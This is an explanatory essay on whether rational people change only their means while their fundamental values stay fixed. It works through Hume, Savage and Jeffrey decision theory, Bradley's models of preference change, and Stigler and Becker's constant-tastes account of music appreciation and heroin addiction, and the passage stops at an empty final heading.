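# Shallow and fundamental values: can derived preferences change while fundamental values stay fixed?

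## Means, ends and the claim that only means change

In philosophy and decision theory, a derived preference is one that a person holds because of a more basic preference together with a belief. A fundamental value is something the person values for itself. Philosophers also call derived preferences instrumental, extrinsic or shallow, and fundamental values terminal, final or ultimate. Someone who drops a career or takes to opera may have undergone a fundamental value change, which is the gain, loss or reordering of at least one fundamental value. Or she may only have learned more about how to get what she already wanted. On the fixed-ends view, a rational person changes only her means, in response to information, and her fundamental values stay the same.

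The usual way to tell means from ends is to keep asking why someone wants a thing. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gives the example of a man who exercises to keep his health, and who wants health because sickness is painful. Hume thought the man could never give a reason for hating pain. The man's liking for exercise is derived, since it depends on his wish for health and his belief that exercise preserves it. If a doctor convinced him that exercise was ruining his heart, he would give it up, but he would feel the same about pain. Hume added that the man might instead say he wants health because he needs it for his work, which earns him money to buy pleasure. So a person can have two reasons for the same preference, and may keep it after losing one of them.

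Decision theorists express this picture in numbers. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how strongly the person wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. She assigns a utility of 20 to making the effort and getting in, −10 to making the effort and failing, and 0 to not applying, and her credence that she would get in is 0.4. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than 0, so she prefers to apply. Suppose she then hears that the competition is stiffer than she thought, and her credence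 drops to 0.3. The expected utility of applying becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so she now prefers not to apply. Her preference between the two acts has reversed, although her utilities for the outcomes are unchanged. In these terms, the fixed-ends view is that a rational person's credences change but her utilities for outcomes do not.

Utility in this sense is not a quantity of pleasure. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a woman who sacrifices some of her own good to reduce the pain of others. If utility meant her own pleasure or welfare, she would count as irrational for failing to maximise it, though at most one could object to her goals. Defenders of fixed ends often name pleasure as the end behind everything else. They may be right, but they need evidence from psychology, because decision theory does not specify what people's ends are.

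### Hume on what reason can do

Hume had set out the main argument for the fixed-ends view twelve years before the *Enquiry*, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. When a person expects pain or pleasure from an object, she feels averse or drawn to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever she takes to be its causes or effects. Reasoning discovers these causal connections, so when her reasoning changes, her actions change with it. But reasoning only directs an impulse she already has. If she cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would not move her at all. This is what Hume meant when he called reason "the slave of the passions".

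Hume concluded that a desire can be unreasonable in only two ways: it may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may have chosen means that will not secure her end. Even then, the fault lies strictly in the judgement, and once she corrects it she gives up the desire without a struggle. In his example, someone who longs for a fruit because she thinks it delicious stops longing for it as soon as she is shown that she is wrong. If a desire involves neither mistake, it is not contrary to reason, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

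In the appendix of 1751, Hume gave reason and taste different roles. Reason discovers how things stand, including which means lead to happiness. Taste, his word for the capacity to feel approval or disgust, provides the first impulse to act. He argued that reason cannot account for ultimate ends, and that there must be some because we cannot go on for ever justifying one end by another. He called virtue, as well as pleasure, desirable on its own account, and the *Treatise* lists original instincts that include benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. He observed that people mistake these instincts for reason because they are often calm. On this account, a man who believes that an argument made him give up one of his ends may instead have a calm desire that has overcome a violent one.

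Hume's thesis is about what reasoning can do to ends, and it leaves open that ends can change in other ways. The same appendix discusses Nero, whose sentiments seem to have changed in such a way. He knew every relevant fact when he killed his mother Agrippina, and before long he could no longer feel the horror that others felt at the deed. Flattery and a long career of crime had hardened him, without his gaining or losing any false belief.

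Getting from Hume to the fixed-ends view requires a further premise, that a change in what someone values is rational only if reasoning produced it. Reasoning alters only beliefs and the choice of means, so on this premise every rational change is a change of means. Without the premise, someone's ends could change without either reasoning or error, as when a taste grows with practice, and the change would be no more irrational than the hatred of pain in Hume's example. Much of the disagreement about particular cases is over whether to accept this premise, though the parties seldom say so.

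### Three claims

A person who says "only the means have changed" might be making any of three claims, and they need very different amounts of support.

The weakest claim is that some preferences change while fundamental values stay fixed. The university applicant and Hume's desire for fruit are both examples. Almost nobody denies that such cases exist.

The fixed-ends view goes much further, because it covers every rational change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further still in 1977, arguing that stable tastes, the same for everyone, could explain even addiction and fashion. The game theorist Ken Binmore is more guarded in *Rational Decisions* (2009). He describes the orthodox position in decision theory as confining rationality to the choice of means, and he is content with this because it keeps the theory uncontroversial. But he acknowledges that the theory therefore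 cannot model people who choose to change their intrinsic preferences by taking up behaviour that is likely to become a habit. This limit on the model leaves open whether people do such things and whether they are rational when they do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives four arguments that underlying preferences are not always stable. Explanations that appeal to habit, imitation or parental influence have often worked well. Behaviour shifts with blood sugar, hormones and age. Most people can remember wanting different things as children. And it is hard to make sense of self-restraint, or of refining one's taste, if tastes cannot change. It is less clear how far these arguments count against the fixed-ends view, which is only about rational change. Its defenders can set aside the effects of hormones as non-rational, or say that low blood sugar makes a sandwich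 more satisfying to someone who already wanted satisfaction. Self-restraint is harder for them to explain, because someone who stays out of casinos for fear of coming to love gambling is reasoning well about a possible change in her own ends.

Another claim is that when only a derived preference changes, no value has really changed. This is a claim about classification, and one can accept it while rejecting the fixed-ends view. For instance, one might hold that reversing a decision about a university application is not a change of values but that becoming a parent often brings one. One can also accept the fixed-ends view and reject the claim about classification. For example, a woman who has given twenty years to a political party for the sake of the poor may conclude that its policies keep them poor. Her unchanged aim of helping the poor may explain the whole change, but her loyalties and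 friendships have still changed, and many people would call that a change in her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both changes that come from new beliefs and changes in basic evaluations as preference change, and then sorts them by source. That seems better, because if "value" excludes anything that new information can rationally change, the fixed-ends view is true by definition for every change that information causes, and no such case could count against it.

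### Three meanings of "fundamental"

The word "fundamental" is as ambiguous as the word "value". Sometimes it just means hard to change. In that sense, the wish not to go hungry is more fundamental than a liking for olives, because the wish lasts a lifetime and the liking may come and go.

Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental when no other preference, together with the person's beliefs, justifies it. Hume's man hates pain fundamentally in this sense. A preference's strength and age don't affect whether it is fundamental. The same preference can be fundamental for one person and derived for another. One believer wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks that God commands the good. Another wants to do good because she wants to obey God. They may behave identically for years. A preference can also be both fundamental and derived for the same person. A citizen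 may favour democracy for itself and also because she thinks it curbs corruption. We can test whether she favours it for itself by asking whether she would still favour it if she stopped believing that it curbs corruption.

Binmore uses "intrinsic" in a stricter sense. He calls a preference intrinsic when it no longer helps to ask why the person has it, because nothing relevant that might happen could alter it. His imaginary decision-maker, Pandora, likes skirts two inches shorter than last year's because she likes to be in fashion. She likes to be in fashion because she dislikes being a figure of fun, which would make her less attractive to boys. Binmore asks for no further reason. A blow to the head might alter almost any preference, so the sensible reading is that nothing the person could learn would alter an intrinsic one, which is how Strohmaier and Messerli present his view. Whether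 a preference is intrinsic also depends on which possibilities count as relevant. Binmore admits that evolution might have made Pandora different, but he disregards this because he does not plan to consider environments in which it did. Her wish to be attractive to boys is therefore intrinsic only relative to the possibilities that the person building the model has decided to include.

In ordinary cases, these meanings don't always apply to the same preferences. The wish to have money is derived for most people, yet it may stay constant from their first job to their death. A fondness for the smell of old books, an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, rests on no other preference but could easily fade. They also describe a sociable person who receives a letter with news of a death and loses all taste for company. The information changed her preference, but not by showing her that parties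 were a poor means to something else she wanted. The preference she lost was therefore fundamental in their sense, though it could not have been intrinsic in Binmore's.

The strength of the fixed-ends view depends on what "fundamental" means. If it means hard to change, the view amounts to little more than the claim that people's more stubborn values mostly stay the same while their other values change. Anyone can accept that, including someone who thinks the stubborn values occasionally change too. If a fundamental preference is instead one that isn't justified by anything else, the view is that no rational person ever gains, loses or reorders the things she values for themselves, which is a substantive claim about people and could be false.

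The claim that only means change is bolder still on Binmore's meaning, where intrinsic preferences are those that no information could change. It is then trivial that intrinsic preferences stay fixed when information arrives, but the claim also implies that every rational person has such preferences and that all her other preferences depend on them. Strohmaier and Messerli report the doubts of the philosopher Richard Bradley, who points out that people want wealth, good looks and health in a wide range of circumstances, but not where these would arouse enough envy to get them killed. He says that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. If Bradley is right, there may be no intrinsic preferences in Binmore's sense for the fixed-ends view to be about. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that this does not affect their own notion of an intrinsic preference, since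 a preference can hold only in some circumstances, and change in others, without depending on any further preference. Some human wants are obviously deeply rooted, but it does not follow that any of them are intrinsic in Binmore's sense.

### The objection to malleable values

The fixed-ends view is often a reply to the claim that human values change. In *Premise one*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, Nora Ammann (2023) raises it as an objection to her own thesis that human values are malleable. Her evidence includes children who grow up to care about different things, people who are unsure what they value, and adults changed by parenthood or a long apprenticeship in an art. She counts a change as genuine when it shows in the person's reasoning and conduct and could have gone another way. If the outcome was inevitable, she says, it might be better described as a latent value unfolding.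 She also excludes what people do at gunpoint.

The objection is that in each of Ammann's examples only a shallow value changed, and that this value was only ever a means to a fundamental one that stayed fixed. Ammann illustrates the objection with two cases. In the first, a person who likes chocolates wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains some, and loses interest when she learns that it doesn't. In the second, a man called Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds, and the objector says that he has merely discovered an effective way of getting pleasure, which he wanted from the start. Given the first person's taste for chocolate and what she learned about the box, losing interest was the only reasonable outcome, so by Ammann's own test her case was never a good candidate for genuine value change. Garry's case is different because he could have ended up bored, or in love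 with jazz.

Ammann notes that the objection is harmless if "fundamental" only means less likely to change, since values can be malleable to different degrees. It conflicts with her thesis if fundamental values are supposed to be fixed and every change in other values is supposed to serve them. She is not convinced by that version, mainly because one can always postulate a deeper end, and the ends offered as explanations tend to become very abstract. These replies have to be tested on particular cases, and they may not work equally well against the yellow box and Garry's poetry.

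In any such case, we have to establish what changed and then ask whether fixed ends could explain it. They usually can, because someone who is free to invent hidden ends and unspoken beliefs can explain almost any life this way. So we also have to ask what we must assume about the person, and whether we have any reason to believe it other than the wish to keep the ends fixed.

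## An empty chocolate box: new information, new preference

Suppose, in Ammann's yellow box example, that a woman's credence that the box holds chocolates is 0.9. A full box gives her a utility of 10, an empty one gives her 0, and carrying the box subtracts 2 in either case. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 2 = 7, and leaving it has a utility of 0, so she prefers to take it. When she opens the box and finds it empty, her credence falls to 0 and the expected utility of taking it falls to −2, so she now prefers to leave it. The utilities she assigns to a full box, an empty box and carrying the box have not changed.

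Milder bad news would not have changed her preference. She breaks even at a credence of 0.2, where the chance of chocolates exactly offsets the trouble of carrying the box. If she had only heard that a colleague had been eating from the box, and had halved her credence to 0.45, taking it would still have had an expected utility of 2.5.

A second woman starts with the same numbers but falls ill after eating chocolate and can no longer stand it. Her credence that the box is full stays at 0.9, but a full box is now worth 0 to her, so taking it has an expected utility of −2. For both women, the expected utility of taking the box has fallen from 7 to −2, so both leave it. But if someone offers them chocolates, only the woman who found the box empty will take one.

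The woman also has reason to judge the two changes differently in advance. If she looks in the box before deciding, she will take it if it is full, for a net gain of 8, and leave it if it is empty. Looking first is therefore worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 to her, compared with 7 for taking the box unopened, so she should welcome the information even though it may end her interest in the box. She has no such reason to welcome a pill that would destroy her taste for chocolate. After taking it, she would leave a box that is probably full, and by her present utilities she would lose the expected gain of 7.

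### The utility of outcomes and the utility of acts

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) traces the standard way of setting out such choices to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage distinguished states of the world, which the person does not control, from outcomes, which she cares about. An act determines which outcome she gets in each state. For the box, this gives a small table.

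| | Box full (credence 0.9) | Box empty (credence 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the box | Chocolates, with a box to carry: 8 | No chocolates, with a box to carry: −2 | 7 |
| Leave the box | No chocolates, nothing to carry: 0 | No chocolates, nothing to carry: 0 | 0 |

Savage's theory has two levels, the utilities of outcomes (the middle columns) and the expected utilities of acts (the last column). The expected utilities depend on both the utilities of outcomes and the credences. When the woman finds the box empty, only the credences and the last column change. When the other woman goes off chocolate, the 8 in the table becomes −2. On the fixed-ends view, a rational person can undergo only the first kind of change.

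This works only if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. Suppose we had described the outcome of taking the box as "she has the yellow box". Its utility would have been 7 before she looked and −2 afterwards, and we would have had to count her loss of interest in an empty box as a change in her ends. Savage avoided this by describing each outcome in every respect that matters to the person, so that nothing she learned about the state of the world could make it better or worse.

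Bradley argues that people can seldom do this. In his example, someone deciding whether to buy health insurance describes the outcomes as amounts of income. She may value the same income more when she is ill, because she has to pay for things she used to do herself, or less, because she enjoys it less. To remove this dependence, she would have to specify how much her friends and family would help, what the state and charities would provide, and how she would feel. Savage's theory also requires that her choice not affect the probabilities of the states, but she may take less care of her health if she is insured. The chocolate box example fits Savage's theory easily because so few things matter in it.

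The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the distinction between states and outcomes. As Bradley explains, rain is a state of the world for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who performs rain dances. In Jeffrey's theory, which he developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, people have attitudes to propositions, and each proposition has a desirability, which one can think of as how welcome the news of its truth would be. The desirability of a proposition A is an average over the different ways in which A could be true:

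V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × V(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × V(A and Sₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are possibilities of which exactly one is true, and P(S₁ | A) is the person's credence in S₁ given A. The formula gives the proposition that the woman takes the box a desirability of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, as before. It also gives a desirability to the proposition that the box is full, whereas Savage's theory assigns no utilities to states. If she is equally likely to take or leave the box, whatever it contains, the proposition that it is full has a desirability of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, and the proposition that it is empty has a desirability of −1. So she can hope that the box is full before she has decided whether to take it.

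Jeffrey's theory is more flexible than Savage's, but it has no separate level for ends. Having chocolates is itself a proposition, and its desirability is an average over the ways of having them, such as fresh or stale, alone or with friends. If she learned that all the chocolates in town were stale, the desirability of having chocolates would fall, just as the desirability of taking the box did. The fixed-ends view needs something in the theory that such news cannot change.

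### Ranking whole worlds

Bradley's solution is to go down to possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things might be, with every question settled. Every other proposition is true in some set of worlds, and its desirability is an average over them. In a single world there is nothing left to average, so no news can alter its desirability by changing the probabilities. In the version that Strohmaier and Messerli give, Bradley's condition for unchanged fundamental preferences is that, for any two worlds ω and ω′,

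v\*(ω) ≥ v\*(ω′) if and only if v(ω) ≥ v(ω′),

where v is the person's desirability function before the change and v\* her function afterwards. In other words, her ranking of worlds is the same before and after. The woman who finds the box empty meets the condition. She still puts carrying home a full box above leaving it, and leaving it above carrying an empty one. The woman who has gone off chocolate now ranks leaving a full box above carrying it home, so she violates the condition.

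A constant ranking of worlds is not quite enough for fixed ends, however. Suppose a woman comes to dread being disappointed by an empty box, so that carrying one home is worth −100 to her instead of −2. She ranks the worlds in the same order as before. But at a credence of 0.9, the expected utility of taking the box is now 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−100) = −2.8, so she leaves it. Her preference between taking and leaving the box has reversed without any new information or change in the ranking. A defender of fixed ends should therefore also require that the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between worlds stay the same.

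Another difficulty is that a world specifies everything, including the woman's own tastes. She might always have ranked eating chocolate while enjoying it above going without, and going without above eating it while it disgusts her. If so, we could say that the illness didn't change her ranking and only affected which of these worlds she could expect to live in. Whether that is right depends on whether she cared about chocolate or about enjoying herself, and we can't use the condition to tell which.

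It is also odd to call a preference between worlds fundamental, since nobody has ever considered a whole world. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist points out that a person may be unable even to conceive of something so complex. He says that worlds normally have only derived value for a person, because they contain things she values in a more basic way. On this account the woman prefers certain worlds because they contain chocolate, whereas the formal theory derives chocolate's desirability from that of worlds. Strohmaier and Messerli likewise take fundamental preferences to be states of a mind with limited storage, which cannot hold a separate preference for every pair of worlds. Bradley's condition is therefore more useful for checking whether someone's ends have changed than for saying what those ends are.

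### Three models of preference change

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) responds to the claim that fixed and universal tastes can explain all behaviour. In it, Bradley compares three models that differ in what can change.

| Model | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Prior beliefs and fundamental desires |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
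| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | Attitudes conditional on whatever has changed |

In classical conditioning, a person becomes certain of some proposition A, and her new credence in any other proposition B is her old credence in B given A. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with two lottery tickets, one in each of the seller's hands. The buyer doesn't mind which she gets. Her credence that the left-hand ticket will win is 0.001 per cent. She has seen that its number is 12345, so her credence that it will win, given that 12345 is the winning number, is 99.999 per cent. When she learns that 12345 has won, her credence that the left-hand ticket is the winner rises to 99.999 per cent, and she wants that ticket very much. If the prize is a million pounds and we measure her utility in pounds, the ticket's value to her has risen from 10 to 999,990.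 Her desire for money hasn't changed, so even an enormous change in a preference can be wholly derived.

An experience can change someone's credences without making her certain of any proposition. Suppose the woman shakes the box instead of lifting the lid, and hears a faint rattle that could be one chocolate or a loose paper cup. Her credence that the box holds chocolates drops from 0.9 to 0.3. Jeffrey conditioning takes these new credences as given and keeps her credences conditional on the box being full or empty the same. If she believed that half of all full boxes contain dark chocolate, her credence that this one does falls from 0.45 to 0.15. Taking the box now has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so she still wants it, though only slightly.

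Both rules assume that the conditional credences do not change, a condition that Bradley calls Rigidity in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*. He notes that Jeffrey denied it holds in general. For example, the empty box might make the woman trust the shop's labels less, which would lower her credence that a box is full given that its label says so. Her fundamental desires need not change, so a failure of Rigidity is no problem for the fixed-ends view.

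Generalised conditioning also lets the desirabilities change. The new desirability of a proposition B is the average of the new desirabilities of the ways B could be true, weighted by their new probabilities. For the woman who has gone off chocolate, taking a full box and taking an empty one are both now worth −2, so taking the box is worth −2 however likely she thinks it is to be full. She can use the model to bring her other preferences into line with her new distaste, but not to explain why she has it or whether she ought to. The model can therefore describe a change in fundamental values without showing that the change was rational.

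In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley treats such changes in preference as judgements, in which a person makes up her mind, and not merely as events that happen to her. He rejects the idea that intrinsic desires plus information mechanically determine preferences. If making up one's mind about what to want is a kind of reasoning, then a person can change her ends by reasoning. The fixed-ends view therefore does not follow even if every rational change has to come from reasoning.

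Generalised conditioning covers reversals between options that the person already ranks, but not cases in which she acquires a preference where she had none, or first becomes aware of an option. This gap is serious because a fundamental value change may be the gain or loss of a value. Strohmaier and Messerli explain that Bradley fills it by representing an unsettled person as a group of "avatars" who disagree. Someone who can't decide how much she likes marzipan might have one avatar for whom it is worth 10 and another for whom it is worth 0, and she makes up her mind by losing one of them.

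Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic and leaves out information in the preferences themselves, such as which options resemble each other and where a ranking has gaps. He compares it with Sven Ove Hansson's model, in which a person who revises one preference changes as little of the rest of her ranking as she can. This dispute is about how a change in one preference should spread to others. It does not affect the chocolate box example, where classical conditioning is enough.

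### When news changes more than beliefs

Information can also change what someone wants without giving her a reason for the change. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a sociable person loses her taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. The other guests at parties will be as witty as ever, so the news gives her no reason to stay at home. It would give her one if the dead man had been the only person who made the parties worth going to. Classical conditioning can represent this variant, but it can represent the original case only if we find some other end for which the letter made parties a worse means.

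The obvious candidate for the fixed value is pleasure. A defender of fixed ends can say that the woman went to parties for enjoyment, that grief has made her unable to enjoy them, and that she has sensibly stopped wanting to go. That may be true of some people. But it implies that she only ever cared about other people's company for the enjoyment it gave her, and the letter is no evidence of that. The letter also made parties unenjoyable for her, rather than informing her that they already were, and she might only find this out at the next one.

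*A model of non-informational preference change* (2009), by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, offers a way to describe such changes. It represents each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which motivate the person. The dimensions of a party might include company, music, noise and distance from home. If company stops motivating her and noise starts to, her ranking of evenings can change completely, although her beliefs about each evening stay the same. The model does not explain why the letter should have this effect, but it lets us describe the change without inventing a belief to account for it.

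These cases suggest that we can test whether a preference changed because a belief did by restoring the old belief and seeing whether the old preference returns. If the woman comes to believe that someone has refilled the yellow box, she will want it again. The woman who stopped liking chocolate will not want it, even if she is sure it is full. Suppose the bereaved woman learns from a second letter, a year later, that the first was a mistake and the man is alive. If she is overjoyed but still can't face a party, her old preference did not depend on the belief she has regained.

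The test can go wrong in both directions. A derived preference may fail to return because something else has changed. The woman may have just eaten a large dinner, or hurt her back so that carrying the box is worth −12 to her instead of −2. We therefore have to hold her other beliefs and her circumstances fixed, which is easy with a box but much harder over a year of someone's life. A preference may also return although it was never derived from the belief. The bereaved woman's grief at the first letter destroyed her taste for company, and her relief at the second might revive it, even though the man's being alive is no reason to enjoy other people's company.

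So if a preference returns, that shows only that it depends on the belief in some way. To show that it is derived, we also have to find something else the person wanted and check that, given the belief, the preferred thing would be a means to it. This is easy for the box, since she wanted chocolates and thought the box contained some. For the letter, nobody has found such a link without supposing that she valued company only as a source of pleasure.

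### Where the reasons stop

The woman might simply like the taste of chocolate, or she might want it for the pleasure it gives her, which she values for itself. Either way, she values chocolate as much after lifting the lid as before. The fixed-ends view can therefore explain her change of preference using only her liking for chocolate, which we can confirm by offering her some, and her belief about the box.

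The view does, however, assume that the reasons stop somewhere, and Strohmaier and Messerli argue that they must. If no preference were fundamental, each would be justified by others, and every chain of reasons would either go on for ever or return to where it started. It cannot go on for ever, because preferences are mental states and a human mind has room for only finitely many. Nor can it form a circle, because justification runs in one direction. Someone who prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money cannot then justify preferring thought to money by her preference for philosophy over finance.

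The argument about infinite chains is strong but not conclusive. People have more preferences than they could store one by one. Someone who always prefers a longer holiday would rather have eight days than seven, nine than eight, and so on without end. But a single rule generates all of these preferences, and we can ask what justifies the rule. An infinite chain of reasons would need a genuinely new reason at every step, and it is hard to believe that anyone has infinitely many.

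Circles are harder to exclude. Two friends may enjoy walking partly because they walk together, and enjoy each other's company partly because of the walks. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that preferences can support each other, so that a person who lost either one would lose the other, but they deny that this is justification. They acknowledge that the philosopher Gilbert Harman disagrees. Someone who thinks preferences are justified by how well they fit together as a whole will reject the demand for a starting point, and the argument gives her no independent reason to accept it.

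They also appeal to the way people talk. Someone who prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5 can often explain how she came to prefer it, perhaps through happy childhood hours with a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking*. But those hours are a cause of her preference, not something else she wants that the smell helps her get.

Bradley doubts that any preference is independent of belief. Strohmaier and Messerli think this could mean either that people would have different preferences in different circumstances, or that every preference a person has already rests on other preferences and beliefs. They accept the first claim and use their argument about chains against the second.

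The first reading fits Bradley's examples of wealth and ice cream better. If someone tells the woman that the chocolates contain poison, she will stop wanting them, because she wants to live. Her wish to live outweighs her liking for chocolate, but it isn't the reason she likes chocolate. So a preference can be sensitive to almost any belief even when she has no further reason for it.

If their argument about chains fails, that is a bigger problem for the fixed-ends view than for decision theory. Bradley points out that maximising expected utility requires only that a person's preferences between acts be consistent with the value she gives to their consequences, not that she value anything unconditionally. Strohmaier and Messerli add that, without fundamental preferences, one could distinguish changes in preference that begin with a belief from those that begin with a desire. Defenders of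 the fixed-ends view could then claim only that rational changes always begin with a belief.

The test gives a mixed result for preferences that are both derived and fundamental. Bradley walks his dog because they both need the exercise and because he likes doing it. If neither of them needed the exercise, he says, he would still go, but less often, and not in foul weather. Suppose that the exercise is worth 3 to him and the pleasure of the walk 2, and that rain subtracts 4. A wet walk is then worth 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so he goes. Without the need for exercise, a wet walk is worth −2 and a dry one 2, so he goes only when it is dry. When he stops believing that they need the exercise, he loses the derived part of his preference but keeps the part he holds for its own sake.

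A mixed preference can also hide a change in someone's ends. One example is the citizen who favours democracy both for itself and as a curb on corruption. Strohmaier and Messerli say we could describe her as having one preference with two supports, or two preferences with the same content. Either way, she might grow cynical and stop caring about democracy for itself, but still support it as a safeguard against corruption. She would vote and argue as before, and still prefer democracy to dictatorship overall, but she would have lost a fundamental value. The loss might become apparent only if she also stopped believing that democracy curbs corruption.

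### Has she changed her values?

The woman's values arguably changed when she lifted the lid. Before, she would have given up anything worth less than 7 to her to get the box, and now she would not take it as a gift. Strohmaier and Messerli count the buyer's new preference for the left-hand lottery ticket as a preference change in the broad sense. People hold many of their professed values, such as thrift, punctuality or a free press, at least partly for the sake of other things. And if Bradley is right that every preference depends on some belief, a rule that values cannot depend on beliefs would leave people with no values.

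On the other side, the woman already preferred to take a full box and leave an empty one before she looked, and she still does. By looking, she learned which preference applied. Similarly, someone who takes an umbrella only on wet days has the same values on dry days.

For the box, the second answer is better. The woman cared about the box only for what she thought it contained, and if her loss of interest counted as a value change, so would changing her mind about which bus to catch. But this answer assumes that she already knew what she would want if the box were empty. People often have no such preference when a belief turns out to be false. A student who has trained for years to be a surgeon, and then learns that she has a tremor, may never have asked herself what she would want instead. Her existing preferences don't already contain the answer, and in working it out she may come to value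 things she did not value before.

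## Music lovers and heroin users: can tastes be constant?

A woman who goes to concerts for ten years may come to spend far more time on music than she did at first. Unlike the woman with the yellow box, she need not have learned any fact that explains the change. The economist Alfred Marshall thought that her taste had changed, since the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, replied that this explains very little, and that we can explain her behaviour better by assuming that her tastes have stayed the same.

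Stigler and Becker's title is the Latin proverb that there is no disputing about tastes. They preferred to read it as saying that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody disputes about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Most people take the proverb to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker's claim is bolder than the fixed-ends view, since it also covers behaviour, such as heroin addiction, that most people would call irrational.

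### How music gets cheaper

In ordinary consumer theory, people get utility from the goods they buy. In Stigler and Becker's version they get it from "commodities", which each household produces for itself out of goods, time and skill. Free evenings are an input, and the commodity is the appreciation of music. The woman's utility function is

U(M, Z),

where M is the amount of music appreciation she produces and Z stands for her other commodities. How much appreciation she gets depends on the time t she spends listening and on her skill S as a listener:

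M = M(t, S).

Her skill in any year depends on her education and on how much music she has appreciated in earlier years. Listening today therefore makes her a better listener later, so she gets more from an hour of music even though the function U stays the same.

Nobody sells music appreciation, so it has no market price, but it does have a "shadow price", which is what she gives up to produce one more unit. Suppose her appreciation is M = S × t, where t is hours of listening, so each hour yields S units. If she could have earned a wage w in that hour, each unit costs her w/S in lost wages. Suppose also that her demand for appreciation has a constant price elasticity of 2, which means that halving the price multiplies the amount she wants by 2² = 4.

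At first her skill is 1 and her wage is £20 an hour. She listens for two hours a week, which gives her 2 units of appreciation at £20 each. Some years later her skill has doubled to 2, and a unit costs her only £10. She now wants 8 units, four times as many as before, which take her four hours. In the model she likes music exactly as much as she did at first, but each hour of listening gives her more appreciation. An observer who saw her listening time double while her wage stayed the same might well conclude that she had come to like music more.

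If skill doubles, appreciation always rises, but listening time rises only if the elasticity is above 1. At an elasticity of 1, she would still listen for two hours. At 0.5, she would want only 1.41 times as much appreciation, and since each hour yields twice as much, she would cut her listening to 71% of what it was.

This example leaves out the investment value of present listening, which improves the woman's skill and so saves her time in later years. The full price of a unit is therefore w/S − A, where A is the present value of the time she will save. If A is £4, her first units cost £16 each instead of £20. A shrinks towards zero as she grows old, because she has fewer years left to benefit. Stigler and Becker concluded that young people have a reason to listen beyond the appreciation they get at the time, and that the habit may well be stronger in youth than in old age.

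This idea of a change of means is wider than the one in the chocolate box example, where the woman revised a credence. The concertgoer may have the same credences about music as before, including the belief that Mozart's quartets are worth hearing, but she can now follow four voices at once where she used to hear a blur. This new ability has changed what she can get from an hour of listening.

We can adapt the test from the chocolate box by taking away the music lover's ability to appreciate music. Suppose she loses most of her hearing. Her skill collapses, appreciating music becomes much harder, and she stops going to concerts. If her taste is unchanged, she should still want the music and be willing to pay a good deal for a device that restores her hearing. If she takes up gardening without regret, the hearing loss seems to have changed her taste as well as her ability.

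### Heroin and the price of euphoria

Stigler and Becker call music a beneficial addiction because past consumption makes the commodity easier to produce. For heroin users, the commodity is euphoria, heroin is the input, and past euphoria instead reduces their capacity to produce more.

Suppose this capacity halves, so each dose gives her half as much euphoria and a unit of euphoria costs twice as much. If her demand for euphoria has an elasticity of 0.5, she will consume 2^(−0.5) = 0.71 times as much of it as before. Because each dose is half as effective, this takes 0.71 ÷ 0.5 = 1.41 times as much heroin. If she used to take ten doses a month, she now takes about fourteen and gets less euphoria from them.

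| | Music | Heroin |
|---|---|---|
| Skill or capacity | × 2 | × 0.5 |
| Shadow price of the commodity | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| Price elasticity | 2 | 0.5 |
| Amount of the commodity | × 4 | × 0.71 |
| Amount of the input | × 2 (listening time) | × 1.41 (heroin) |

Stigler and Becker argue that the user's heroin use grew because her demand for euphoria was inelastic to begin with. This reverses the usual explanation, that addicts don't respond much to price because they are addicted. If the elasticity had been 2, the same loss of capacity would have cut her euphoria to a quarter and her heroin use to a half, so nobody would have called her an addict.

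Each dose of heroin also makes later euphoria more expensive, which adds to the price of present use. A person who foresees this may never start. If she starts anyway, the model implies that preventing her would make her worse off. In the model, "harmful" means only that present use reduces future capacity, not that the user is making a mistake. The conclusion that preventing her would make her worse off depends entirely on the assumption that her tastes are constant. If heroin changes what she wants, the choices she makes as an addict may not serve the ends she had before she started.

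### Fashion, habit and advertising

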